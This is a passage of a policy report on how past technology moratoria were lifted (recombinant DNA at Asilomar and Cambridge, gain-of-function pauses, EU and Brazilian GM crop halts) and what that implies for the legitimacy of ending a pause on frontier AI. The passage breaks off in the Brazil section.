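# How technology moratoria have been lifted, and what that implies for pausing AI

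## What is a technology moratorium, and what counts as its end?

A technology moratorium is a halt, described as temporary by those who impose it, on developing, releasing or selling a technology. Governments, research funders and scientists have imposed many, including moratoria on genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear tests, research with human fetuses, and experiments that splice DNA from different organisms. Some people now want one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of the debate is about whether a halt should begin and whether anyone could enforce it. There is less discussion of what would end the halt and who would have agreed to end it.

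The proposals mostly leave open what would end a moratorium. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which surveys past treaties for usable exit terms, begins by noting that it remains unclear which conditions should relax the limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a long moratorium but holds that planners can mostly put off deciding what to do during it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a fixed term, a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines, but *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that nobody has yet worked out what would justify ending it early, extending it or changing its scope. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its ban but doesn't define the phrase.

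### Moratoria, bans and halts that nobody declared

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment granted by the emperor. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define the modern sense as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. A moratorium falls between consent and a ban, which is presumed to be permanent. It may be followed by a full ban, a free resumption of the activity, or a resumption under rules.

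In practice, the distinction between a moratorium and a ban is often unclear, sometimes deliberately. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan observed that "moratorium" can mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example was a series of congressional bars on federal money for fetal research. He judged that Congress intended them to be permanent. They were temporary only because Congress authorises and funds the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, for limited periods.

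A moratorium can also be de facto, when authorities stop approving anything although no law declares a halt. In 1999, enough European Union member states to block new approvals of GM products announced that they would do so until stricter rules were in place. Almost everyone called the result a moratorium, but the EU told a World Trade Organization panel that there had never been one, only the normal caution of a prudent government. The American halt on fetal research also had a de facto phase. Federal rules required an ethics board to review certain proposals, but the board lost its budget and closed in 1980, and no one replaced it, so those proposals could not be approved. Halts like these are hard to end because no clause sets conditions for ending them and no official accepts responsibility for them.

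Moratoria also differ in which activity they stop. A halt on research forbids experiments. A halt on release allows laboratory work but keeps the product out of fields, patients or public networks, and a halt on commercial use may allow trials while forbidding sale. In 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium on heritable human gene editing that covered only clinical use (BioCentury, *Researchers call for global moratorium, not outright ban, on germline editing*, 2019). For AI, the corresponding stages are training a model, releasing it and selling services built on it. Two people who both say "pause AI" may therefore want very different policies, one a halt to training and the other a halt to sales.

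Purpose divides moratoria as well, and here the consequences for the exit are large. Herzog and Parson reviewed twelve cases and found three kinds of purpose:

- Risk management: the halt buys time to study a danger and build controls, so it should end when those exist.
- Bargaining: parties freeze some tempting or provocative act, such as testing weapons, while they negotiate, and the halt has done its job once they have a deal.
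- Principled conflict: opponents think the activity wrong whatever its consequences. No study will satisfy them, and they accept a moratorium because they lack the votes for a ban.

Slightly more than half of the twelve cases fit one kind cleanly, but only one, the American halt on fetal research, was purely a conflict of principle. People who oppose a technology on principle usually need allies who worry about its risks, so a coalition can agree to start a moratorium without agreeing, even privately, on what would end it. A moratorium's stated purpose can also be a poor guide to its real one. Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2011), in *Moratoria in International Politics*, compared the EU's GM halt with the International Whaling Commission's halt on commercial whaling. Both formally postponed a decision until scientists had done more research. In practice, they found, the GM halt eased a political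 dispute in which the EU was under pressure from its own members and the United States, while the whaling halt was a moral condemnation of killing whales. If that is right, new research was never likely to end either moratorium.

A pause on frontier AI could attract backers of all three kinds: people who want time for safety research, governments that fear a race, and people who think nobody should build such systems at all.

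### How a moratorium ends

An exit condition is something that must be true, or a decision someone must make, before a moratorium is relaxed or ended. Herzog and Parson sort written exit conditions into dates, external conditions and decision rules, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. In practice, moratoria have ended in at least six ways, a wider range than the written terms cover.

- The halt expires. A sunset clause ends it on a set date unless someone renews it, so the work of mustering a majority falls on those who want it to continue. Renewal can become a habit, as it did with the fetal research bars.
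- Someone declares a condition met. The 2019 germline proposal would have lasted until an international framework set the terms for permitted uses. Conditions of this sort need a judge, and proposals often forget to appoint one.
- Politicians decide to end it. In January 1993 the newly elected President Clinton urged Congress to lift the bar on fetal research, and Congress removed it that year. No new finding about fetuses prompted this; an election did.
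- A court or trade body undermines it. US export controls on encryption software were a standing restriction, not a moratorium, but they show the mechanism. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, traces their collapse in the late 1990s partly to court cases about free speech.
- The definition changes, or a new technique falls outside it. In 1995 researchers proposed to prevent an inherited disease by moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg, which would replace the faulty mitochondria (small structures in the cell with genes of their own). The change would pass to later generations, which is what the rules on inherited gene therapy aimed to stop. But it involved no gene splicing, and Cook-Deegan concluded that it would mostly escape the American review system while probably counting as a crime in Germany.
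- Use outruns the law. While the encryption controls were still in force, Vermeer notes, motivated users got hold of strong encryption anyway.

Some moratoria do not end. The moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea became a full prohibition. The one on nuclear testing has become something close to a norm. When Herzog and Parson wrote, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing it, even though no comprehensive test ban treaty was in force.

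Because of this variety, "lifted" needs two meanings. A moratorium is lifted in law when the prohibition has gone, and lifted in practice when people use the technology. Either can happen years before the other. The EU broke its de facto moratorium in April 2004 by approving a GM product under its new procedures, yet years later nine member states, by Herzog and Parson's count, still blocked GM cultivation on their territory. In the fetal research case, work continued before the legal bar fell. Throughout the halt on federal money, private clinics carried on with research into in vitro fertilisation, outside the federal rules. Congress's technology assessment office complained in 1988 that the government had thereby given up its most direct means of influencing the work. When the legal bar fell in 1993, NIH moved cautiously and was still taking advice the following year on how to use its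 restored authority. By 1995 Congress was writing new restrictions into annual spending law.

For AI, the second meaning may matter more, because a prohibition can remain law while developers train models where it does not apply.

### What would count as consent

Whether ending a pause on frontier AI is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is wise. People treat a decision as legitimate when they accept that those who made it had the right to, and so go along with it even if they would have chosen differently. Scharpf, a German political scientist, calls legitimacy relational because the justification a decision needs depends on its stakes. A decision that touches vital interests or deep convictions needs very strong arguments if the losers are not to resort to disobedience or protest. Permission to build machines that some of the public expects to be catastrophic therefore needs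 far more justification than a rule about the curvature of cucumbers.

Scharpf also separated two sources of legitimacy, and Schmidt (2010) added a third in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. She explains them using Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people.

Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people and representation of them, through elections, referendums and parliaments that respond to what voters want. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve problems for the people. Throughput legitimacy is Schmidt's term for the quality of the governing process between the two. It depends on whether officials are accountable and reasonably efficient, whether outsiders can see what they are doing, and whether organised groups get a hearing. She describes this as governing with the people.

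Ending a pause because engineers had shown the systems to be safe would have output legitimacy if the systems then proved safe, even if nobody had voted. A referendum would give the decision input legitimacy, even if the voters turned out to be wrong. In either case, closed meetings with the companies concerned would damage throughput legitimacy. The three can support one another, as Schmidt stresses, but good procedure is a weak substitute for the other two, because officials can publish every document and hold every hearing on a decision that the public never wanted and that works out badly.

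These ideas are too general to apply to a seed licence or a laboratory guideline. The five consent tests below turn them into questions whose answers can be found. The tests were devised for this report and are not an established standard. Later sections apply them briefly to each main case.

1. Did a body with authority decide? A parliament, a regulator acting within its powers or a binding vote passes. A company or a group of scientists deciding for everyone else does not.
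2. Were those affected heard? This covers people who bear the risks as well as people who expect the benefits.
3. Were they informed? They need the relevant facts before the decision, in a form they can use.
4. Could the answer have been no? A consultation held after the real decision fails here, however many people attend.
5. Did the decision last, and did people accept it?

The first two come mainly from input legitimacy, the third from throughput legitimacy, and the fourth from both, since people barely participate if their input cannot change the decision. The fifth is a proxy for output legitimacy, because decisions that turn out badly tend not to last. It is also the easiest to misread, because exhaustion can look like acceptance. Herzog and Parson suggest that the EU's GM halt may have reduced conflict simply by exhausting both sides.

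The American decision of 1993 shows that lifting a moratorium can pass some of the tests and fail others. Elected politicians made the decision, and they could have refused, as earlier ones had. Expert commissions had been airing the arguments in public since the 1970s, so the decision does reasonably well on the second and third tests, at least for people who followed those arguments. It fails the fifth badly, because within about two years the fight had moved to the annual spending bills, where Cook-Deegan warned it could recur every year. Proper authority did not settle the matter, because the underlying dispute was about abortion and neither side had changed its mind.

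### How far past cases can guide

None of the available collections of cases is a random sample. Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had been put in place, had attracted significant American or international debate, and had been written about adequately by other scholars. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew on cases selected because somebody had a strong incentive to use a technology but hesitated or held back. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering largely because influential people were already offering them as models for AI. These choices suit their authors' purposes, but the resulting samples can't be used to estimate what share of moratoria end within ten years.

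The direction of the bias is unclear. Contested pauses attract more attention, so a pause that expired quietly has probably left little literature behind, and the well-known cases may make endings look harder than they usually are. But technologies that people gave up for good are also easily forgotten, as Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). In his account, failures of arms control are remembered better than weapons that nobody built. Observers then tend to assume that an abandoned technology was unworkable, when sometimes a treaty, public pressure or a bureaucratic feud stopped it. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but many still need proper analysis, so the true number could be well above or below that.

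People can draw opposite lessons from even a well-understood case. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat it as a warning about rivalry, secrecy and sovereignty, but some also take it as evidence that a new technology can briefly make people willing to consider very ambitious proposals.

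AI differs from crops and reactors in ways that affect how a halt could end. Inspectors can find and count fissile material, and cell cultures and patients are physical and already subject to laboratory and clinical rules. AI development produces model weights and code, which Vermeer considers much harder to control, citing encryption as a cautionary example. The scientists who paused gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s were a fairly small community and broadly agreed on the risks. In 2024 Vermeer saw no such agreement about AI, and thought a moratorium unlikely to succeed without it. Maas lists features that helped earlier restraint: long development paths with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, he judged all of them absent or weaker for AI. His judgment about public aversion is the most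 likely to be out of date.

Reversibility is probably the most serious difference. A government that permits a reactor can change its mind during the years of construction, and one that licenses a crop can refuse the next season's seed, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Most past decisions to lift a moratorium could later be reversed, and some of the public's tolerance may have depended on that.

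## How did scientists and their funders lift their own research pauses?

Researchers who pause their own work usually also decide when to resume it. The best-known example concerns recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. Molecular biologists paused part of this research in July 1974 and resumed most of it seven months later. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked a panel of residents whether to end it. The biologists and the panel both concluded that the work could go ahead under containment, but only Cambridge's decision had much claim to public consent.

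### What the Berg letter halted

Scientists in the field asked the US National Academy of Sciences at a 1973 conference to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the Academy turned to a committee chaired by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. The committee replied with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July and became known as the Berg letter. Its eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique. They worried mainly about *E. coli*, the bacterium in which most of the DNA would be copied, because strains of it live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

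The moratorium was narrow. The signers asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They asked only that researchers carefully weigh plans to copy ordinary animal DNA in bacteria, which was a much larger category of work. They admitted that they were acting on potential risks, since they had hardly any data on actual ones. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

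The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The "or" turned out to matter, because it allowed work to restart while the hazards were still unknown, provided somebody had a convincing way to contain them. The letter didn't say who would judge whether either condition had been met, but it called for an international meeting of scientists early the following year and for an advisory committee at NIH to write guidelines. That gave the pause a rough date and a place where it could end, which is more than many moratoria have had.

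### Restarting before anyone knew the risks

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists came from several countries, along with some lawyers and, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes, a selected group of journalists. The scientists knew little more about the hazards than the signers had known in July. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, wrote that evaluating the risks had proved extremely difficult and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria would fare in the outside world. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should proceed, because they now had a scheme for containing it.

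The scheme matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. DNA from warm-blooded animals, for instance, started at the moderate level because it was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, while most DNA from cold-blooded animals could start at the low level. At the minimal level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the high level, they worked behind air locks, in rooms kept at low pressure so that air flowed inward, and showered on leaving. The scheme also added biological barriers to these physical ones, namely bacteria and carrier DNA so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could partly substitute one kind of barrier for the other, so a safer bacterium could justify a less elaborate room.

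Two other features helped make this acceptable. Protection was to be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved, so nobody had to claim that the first classification was right. The pause also continued, with no new end date, for a small set of experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and large-scale cultures that could make harmful products.

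The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety. Their statement does not address biological weapons or whether anyone should alter human genes, a question that returned decades later with the editing of human embryos. It deals with commercial use mainly by warning that serious problems might arise later in industry, medicine and agriculture. Keeping the agenda short had a practical purpose, since many participants feared that Congress would legislate if they failed to agree. Harvard International Review quotes one participant who thought the guidelines were probably the fastest way to resume research.

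NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. Until then, scientists had only the conference statement and whatever national codes existed. NIH kept the conference's basic design, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and a separate scale for biological containment. It also made compliance a condition of its grants, which gave the rules some force in universities, but companies spending their own money did not have to follow them.

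In 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, even by accident. Tests in mice then found that a virus's DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus was by itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed little special containment. The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would extend oversight to all biohazards in the research it covers while cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

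### Judges in their own case

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and democracy, are among the best-known critics of Asilomar as a model. They object more to the scientists deciding what the risks were than to any mistakes the scientists made about them. The scientists defined the problem as microbes escaping from laboratories, which made biologists the obvious people to solve it. Questions about who wanted the technology, who would own it and what it should be used for came up only once the research was well under way, if at all.

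Some people made much the same objections at the time. The Boston chapter of Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists, argued in the organisation's *Current Opinion* (1976) that the grading of experiments was subjective because it relied on ideas about "higher" and "lower" organisms rather than measurements of danger. If the grading was wrong, the supposedly safer experiments could be the more dangerous ones, because they had almost no physical barriers around them. The group wanted a national moratorium, including on industrial and biological warfare research, until there were democratic procedures for making decisions.

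Berg and other defenders reply that containment worked and the rules adapted. Decades of recombinant DNA research have produced no known harm to public health, and the scientists had planned from the start to reassess the rules. But if the hazards were as small as later evidence suggested, sloppy containment would probably have produced the same safety record, so the record doesn't show how well self-governance handles a real danger. The changes to the rules are better evidence, although nearly all of them loosened restrictions, which the data supported and researchers also wanted. Nobody found out whether the same people would have tightened the rules as readily after bad news.

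Asilomar therefore does poorly on most of the consent tests and well on the last. The scientists had no public authority to decide for everyone else, although NIH supplied some the following year. Those who would bear the risk of an escape, from laboratory technicians to neighbours, had little say. The participants were well informed, and journalists reported the arguments to a wider audience, but mostly as news of what the scientists had agreed. The participants could have refused to let the research resume, and for a few experiments they did, but most of them wanted to get back to work. The decision nevertheless lasted. By contrast, the American fetal research decision of 1993 was made with proper authority but did not produce a lasting settlement.

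The feared harm never appeared, which may be why the public didn't ask who had allowed the research to resume. Consent that depends on nothing going wrong is fragile, and frontier AI developers would have a weaker claim to it. Harvard International Review points out that the recombinant DNA researchers were largely academics, whereas most AI developers work for private companies with products to sell.

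### Cambridge asks its residents

Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. After a local weekly reported on the dispute, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, a journalist's history of the city's biotechnology industry. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 containment levels. Less tightly contained work continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Science for the People complained that this work was allowed to continue and that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

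The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter to the council how he chose its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a board of scientists, because a dispute among scientists had brought the question to the city and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. So he appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor who ran a business. The city's health commissioner chaired the board. None of the members did this kind of research, but two were physicians, one of them a specialist in infectious disease.

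Sullivan asked the board to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the universities' own safety committees. According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week for four months and heard each side in turn, like a jury, and the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case. In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the work proceed, with conditions. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work.

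Meanwhile the council had extended the moratorium, by four months according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* or by three according to its *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council passed its ordinance 9–0 on 7 February 1977, exactly seven months after the first vote, which fits a four-month extension. Even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour, according to the Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

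The terms help to explain the unanimity. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it, and added local conditions:

- Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative whom the city's health policy board approved.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms, and institutions had to try to monitor whether these survived in laboratory workers.
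- A permanent city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.
- Anything riskier than P3 work with those weakened organisms remained forbidden.

Cambridge's rules also provided for the widely expected loosening of NIH's standards. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee still had to review and approve it before it could go ahead. Harvard disliked this sort of local control and wanted Congress to give the federal government control of the standards.

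Cambridge meets the consent tests far better than Asilomar. An elected council decided, and it could plainly have refused, since the first vote had been close and the mayor wanted a ban. The nine or so board members had the facts and four months to study them, though this did not inform the whole city. Those affected got a good but imperfect hearing, given the complaint about Harvard's list of speakers. The decision also lasted. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council had revived the board to consider commercial manufacture. The council extended the rules the following year, and the version posted as *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (City of Cambridge, 2022) still has a standing biosafety committee, under a slightly different name.

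The two cases are partly complementary, however. The board started from the NIH guidelines, which had grown out of Asilomar, so it did not have to invent containment levels. It asked whether the guidelines were good enough for its neighbours and what else the city should demand, which residents could do in four months. Whether a similar panel could do the same for frontier AI depends partly on whether it has a technical scheme of comparable quality to examine.

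### Pausing work on more dangerous pathogens

Later pauses covered experiments that give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. This work is often called gain-of-function research. Supporters hope it will help them anticipate outbreaks and design vaccines, but critics fear it could cause an outbreak.

In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories, in the Netherlands and the United States, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a voluntary 60-day pause to allow time for discussion. It lasted about a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared that the pause had served its purpose and that work could resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. American-funded laboratories had to wait for the US government to finish its rules.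 Much as at Asilomar, the researchers started the pause and announced its end, but this time governments had partial control over when work could resume.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which a panel of officials would review the riskiest proposals before they received money. The government thus lifted the pause by adopting a review procedure, not by finding that the research was safe. Scientists had not settled whether the benefits justified the danger, and the framework left that question to be argued one project at a time.

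The Covid-19 pandemic and the argument over whether the virus had come from a laboratory made the subject much more contentious. In February 2022 the government asked its biosecurity advisers to evaluate the framework (NSABB 2023), and in 2024 it issued a broader policy to replace it. The new policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the meantime, the order also suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

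The 120 days ran out in early September 2025 with no new policy, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) noted at the time, but the suspension stayed in place. Officials faced no obvious consequences for missing the deadline, and researchers could only wait. Forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold a year later, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is very different from the engineered pandemic virus that most people had in mind.

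The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It turns part of the pause into a funding ban. Federal agencies may not fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. They may fund research that might fall into that category only after a single independent board has reviewed it. Without new legislation, the government mostly cannot restrict work funded entirely with private money. The policy also does not forbid purely computational research unless the research involves a country or organisation on a restricted list.

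The public has little role in this arrangement compared with Cambridge. Officials and experts will make up the national board. Universities must set up their own review committees, but the government only encourages them to include local residents. The board will, however, have to publish an annual account of its recommendations.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, said in an article carried by 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, because so much depends on how officials apply it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology said the prohibited categories were so broad that they would hamper responses to outbreaks. Vague boundaries matter more under a ban than under a review system, because a researcher who fails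 to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The 2025 suspension will lift once agencies have issued their guidance and the review board exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The board was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, though another passage gives agencies until mid-January 2027. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused, and by early December there was no public sign of the guidance.

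## How did GM crop moratoria end in Europe, Brazil and Kenya, and why has India's not?

Seed companies began selling genetically modified crops widely in the mid-1990s, two decades after Asilomar. Most of these crops were herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that farmers can then spray over the whole field. The insect-resistant ones, called Bt crops, make an insect-killing protein using a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*.

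The European Union, Brazil, Kenya and India all halted some or all GM crops. Europe lifted its halt by adopting new rules, although farmers there still grow almost no GM crops. Brazilian farmers planted smuggled seed until their government legalised it. Kenya's cabinet lifted its ban in 2022, and judges then suspended the decision. India has never lifted its 2010 halt on a GM aubergine.

### Europe's undeclared halt

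Under a 1990 directive, a company seeking European approval for a GM crop applied to one member state. If that country's regulator supported the crop but another country objected, the decision passed to a committee of national officials and then to ministers. The ministers could approve the crop by a qualified majority, which gives larger countries more votes. If they reached no decision within three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to approve it. No single government had a veto, and the directive had no provision for suspending the approval system.

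The EU nevertheless approved no applications from October 1998 until at least August 2003, after approving nine before then, according to *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system* by Global Farmer Network, which sides with farmers who use the technology. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had enough votes to block a qualified majority. The Commission could have approved products itself once the ministers deadlocked, but for years it didn't press the matter. The BSE ("mad cow") crisis had recently damaged trust in food regulators, and few officials wanted to be blamed for forcing GM food on an angry public.

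USTR, the US government's trade office, complained that more than 25 products were waiting for a decision, and that some had hardly moved since 1998. Six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) went further and banned particular products that the EU had already approved, using a safeguard clause intended for responding to evidence of risk.

The five governments had said what they wanted, so the halt had something close to an exit condition, and the EU began working to meet it. A 2001 directive on releasing GM organisms required fuller risk assessments, monitoring after approval and public consultation, and limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations followed in 2003. One required labels on food and feed made from GM crops, even when no test could detect the altered DNA. The other required companies to keep records so that officials could trace a product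 back through the supply chain.

The new rules took full effect in April 2004, but they won over few opponents. That month ministers voted on Bt11, an insect-resistant sweet maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. France and several other governments that had demanded the rules still voted against it, others abstained, and neither side had a qualified majority. The Commission then approved the maize on its own authority on 19 May, a few weeks after the date Herzog and Parson give for the end of the halt. The approval let companies import the maize as food but did not let anyone plant it.

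The EU met the condition, but this did not produce agreement. The Commission ended the halt by using a power it had held throughout. The new rules mainly gave it a respectable reason to do so.

### What the trade case decided

Meanwhile, in May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina had filed a complaint against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which set up a panel that August. The three countries blamed both the national bans and the Commission's "wait-and-see" attitude, according to Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006). They dated the moratorium from October 1998, according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel dated it from June 1999, the month of the five governments' declaration.

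The WTO panel's report, published on 29 September 2006, found that a general de facto moratorium had existed, which the EU had "categorically" denied (WTO, 2006). According to a summary of the provisional version by the environmental policy institute IISD, the panel also found that the moratorium had unduly delayed decisions on 24 products, and that the countries with national bans had not produced enough scientific evidence of risk to justify them. But the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium, because it accepted that the 2004 approval had ended it.

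The EU argued that it had a right to keep GM products off the market until it had assessed them carefully, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The ruling left that right largely intact. Lim and Lim (2006), in *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, pointed out that countries could still pass strict laws and reject applications, and that the panel had faulted the EU only for failing to apply its own rules. Lim and Lim opposed GM crops and had an interest in reading the ruling narrowly, but their reading was fair. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe.

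Its ruling also did not end the halt, which by then had been over for two years. The threat of a ruling may have encouraged the Commission to act in 2004. But the EU had begun rewriting its rules well before anyone complained, so the trade case probably sped up the end of the halt more than it caused it.

### Imports without cultivation

The EU now imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, mostly GM and mostly for animal feed. Shoppers rarely notice, because meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label. European supermarkets have largely kept labelled GM food off their shelves. In the EU's Eurobarometer survey in 2010, six years after the halt ended, about a quarter of respondents favoured encouraging the development of GM food and about six in ten opposed doing so.

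European farmers have grown few GM crops. The only one they grow commercially is MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. They grow it mostly in Spain, and even at its peak it covered only about 150,000 hectares, or 1–2% of the EU's maize. The EU has since approved one other GM crop for planting, a potato that makes starch for industry, but its maker stopped selling it in Europe within two years.

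National bans also continued after the WTO ruling. France banned MON810 in 2008 and Germany in 2009. When the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary drop their bans, other governments sided with them by a qualified majority.

In 2015 an EU directive let member states ban the cultivation of a GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, without arguing that the crop was dangerous. Within months, seventeen countries had opted out across their whole territory, and so had Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This was more honest than the earlier safeguard bans, which had required governments to present a political objection as a scientific one. Some supporters hoped that countries free to refuse a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else, but that hasn't happened, and the EU has approved no new GM crop for cultivation since.

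### Changing what counts as GM

The EU has begun to end what remains of the halt by changing which crops its full GM rules cover. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that those rules applied to gene-edited crops. Gene editing can change a gene at a chosen point without adding one from an unrelated species. In 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for new genomic techniques (NGTs), a group of newer ways to alter a plant's DNA that includes gene editing. Member states and Parliament reached a provisional deal on the law in December 2025.

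The law sorts plants by the changes in the finished plant, whichever method produced them, according to Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, they will treat it much like an ordinary crop. All other plants go into category 2 and stay under GM rules. Category 2 also includes any plant with either of the two traits behind the original dispute, herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticide, however small the change.

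Member states may still ban cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* by ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops. For category 1 plants, countries lose the right to opt out, and companies will have to label the seed but not the food.

Parliament approved the text on 17 June 2026. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reported that members first rejected amendments that would have reopened the December deal. Because Parliament made no changes, the law counted as adopted and only had to be signed and published (Council of the European Union, 2026). It applies two years after it enters into force, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

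Elected bodies made this decision openly after three years of argument, and they could have refused. Supporters argue, reasonably, that it only stops regulators from treating identical plants differently because of how they were bred. But the halt began in 1999 with a demand for labels and tracing, and the new law removes the label for category 1 food. Nobody knows whether consumers will accept that, because the food has not yet been sold under these rules.

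### Brazil legalises what farmers had already planted

In 1998 CTNBio, Brazil's expert biosafety commission, cleared Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which tolerates the herbicide glyphosate. Greenpeace and the consumer group IDEC sued, and federal judges imposed a moratorium, blocking commercial planting until the environmental effects were studied.

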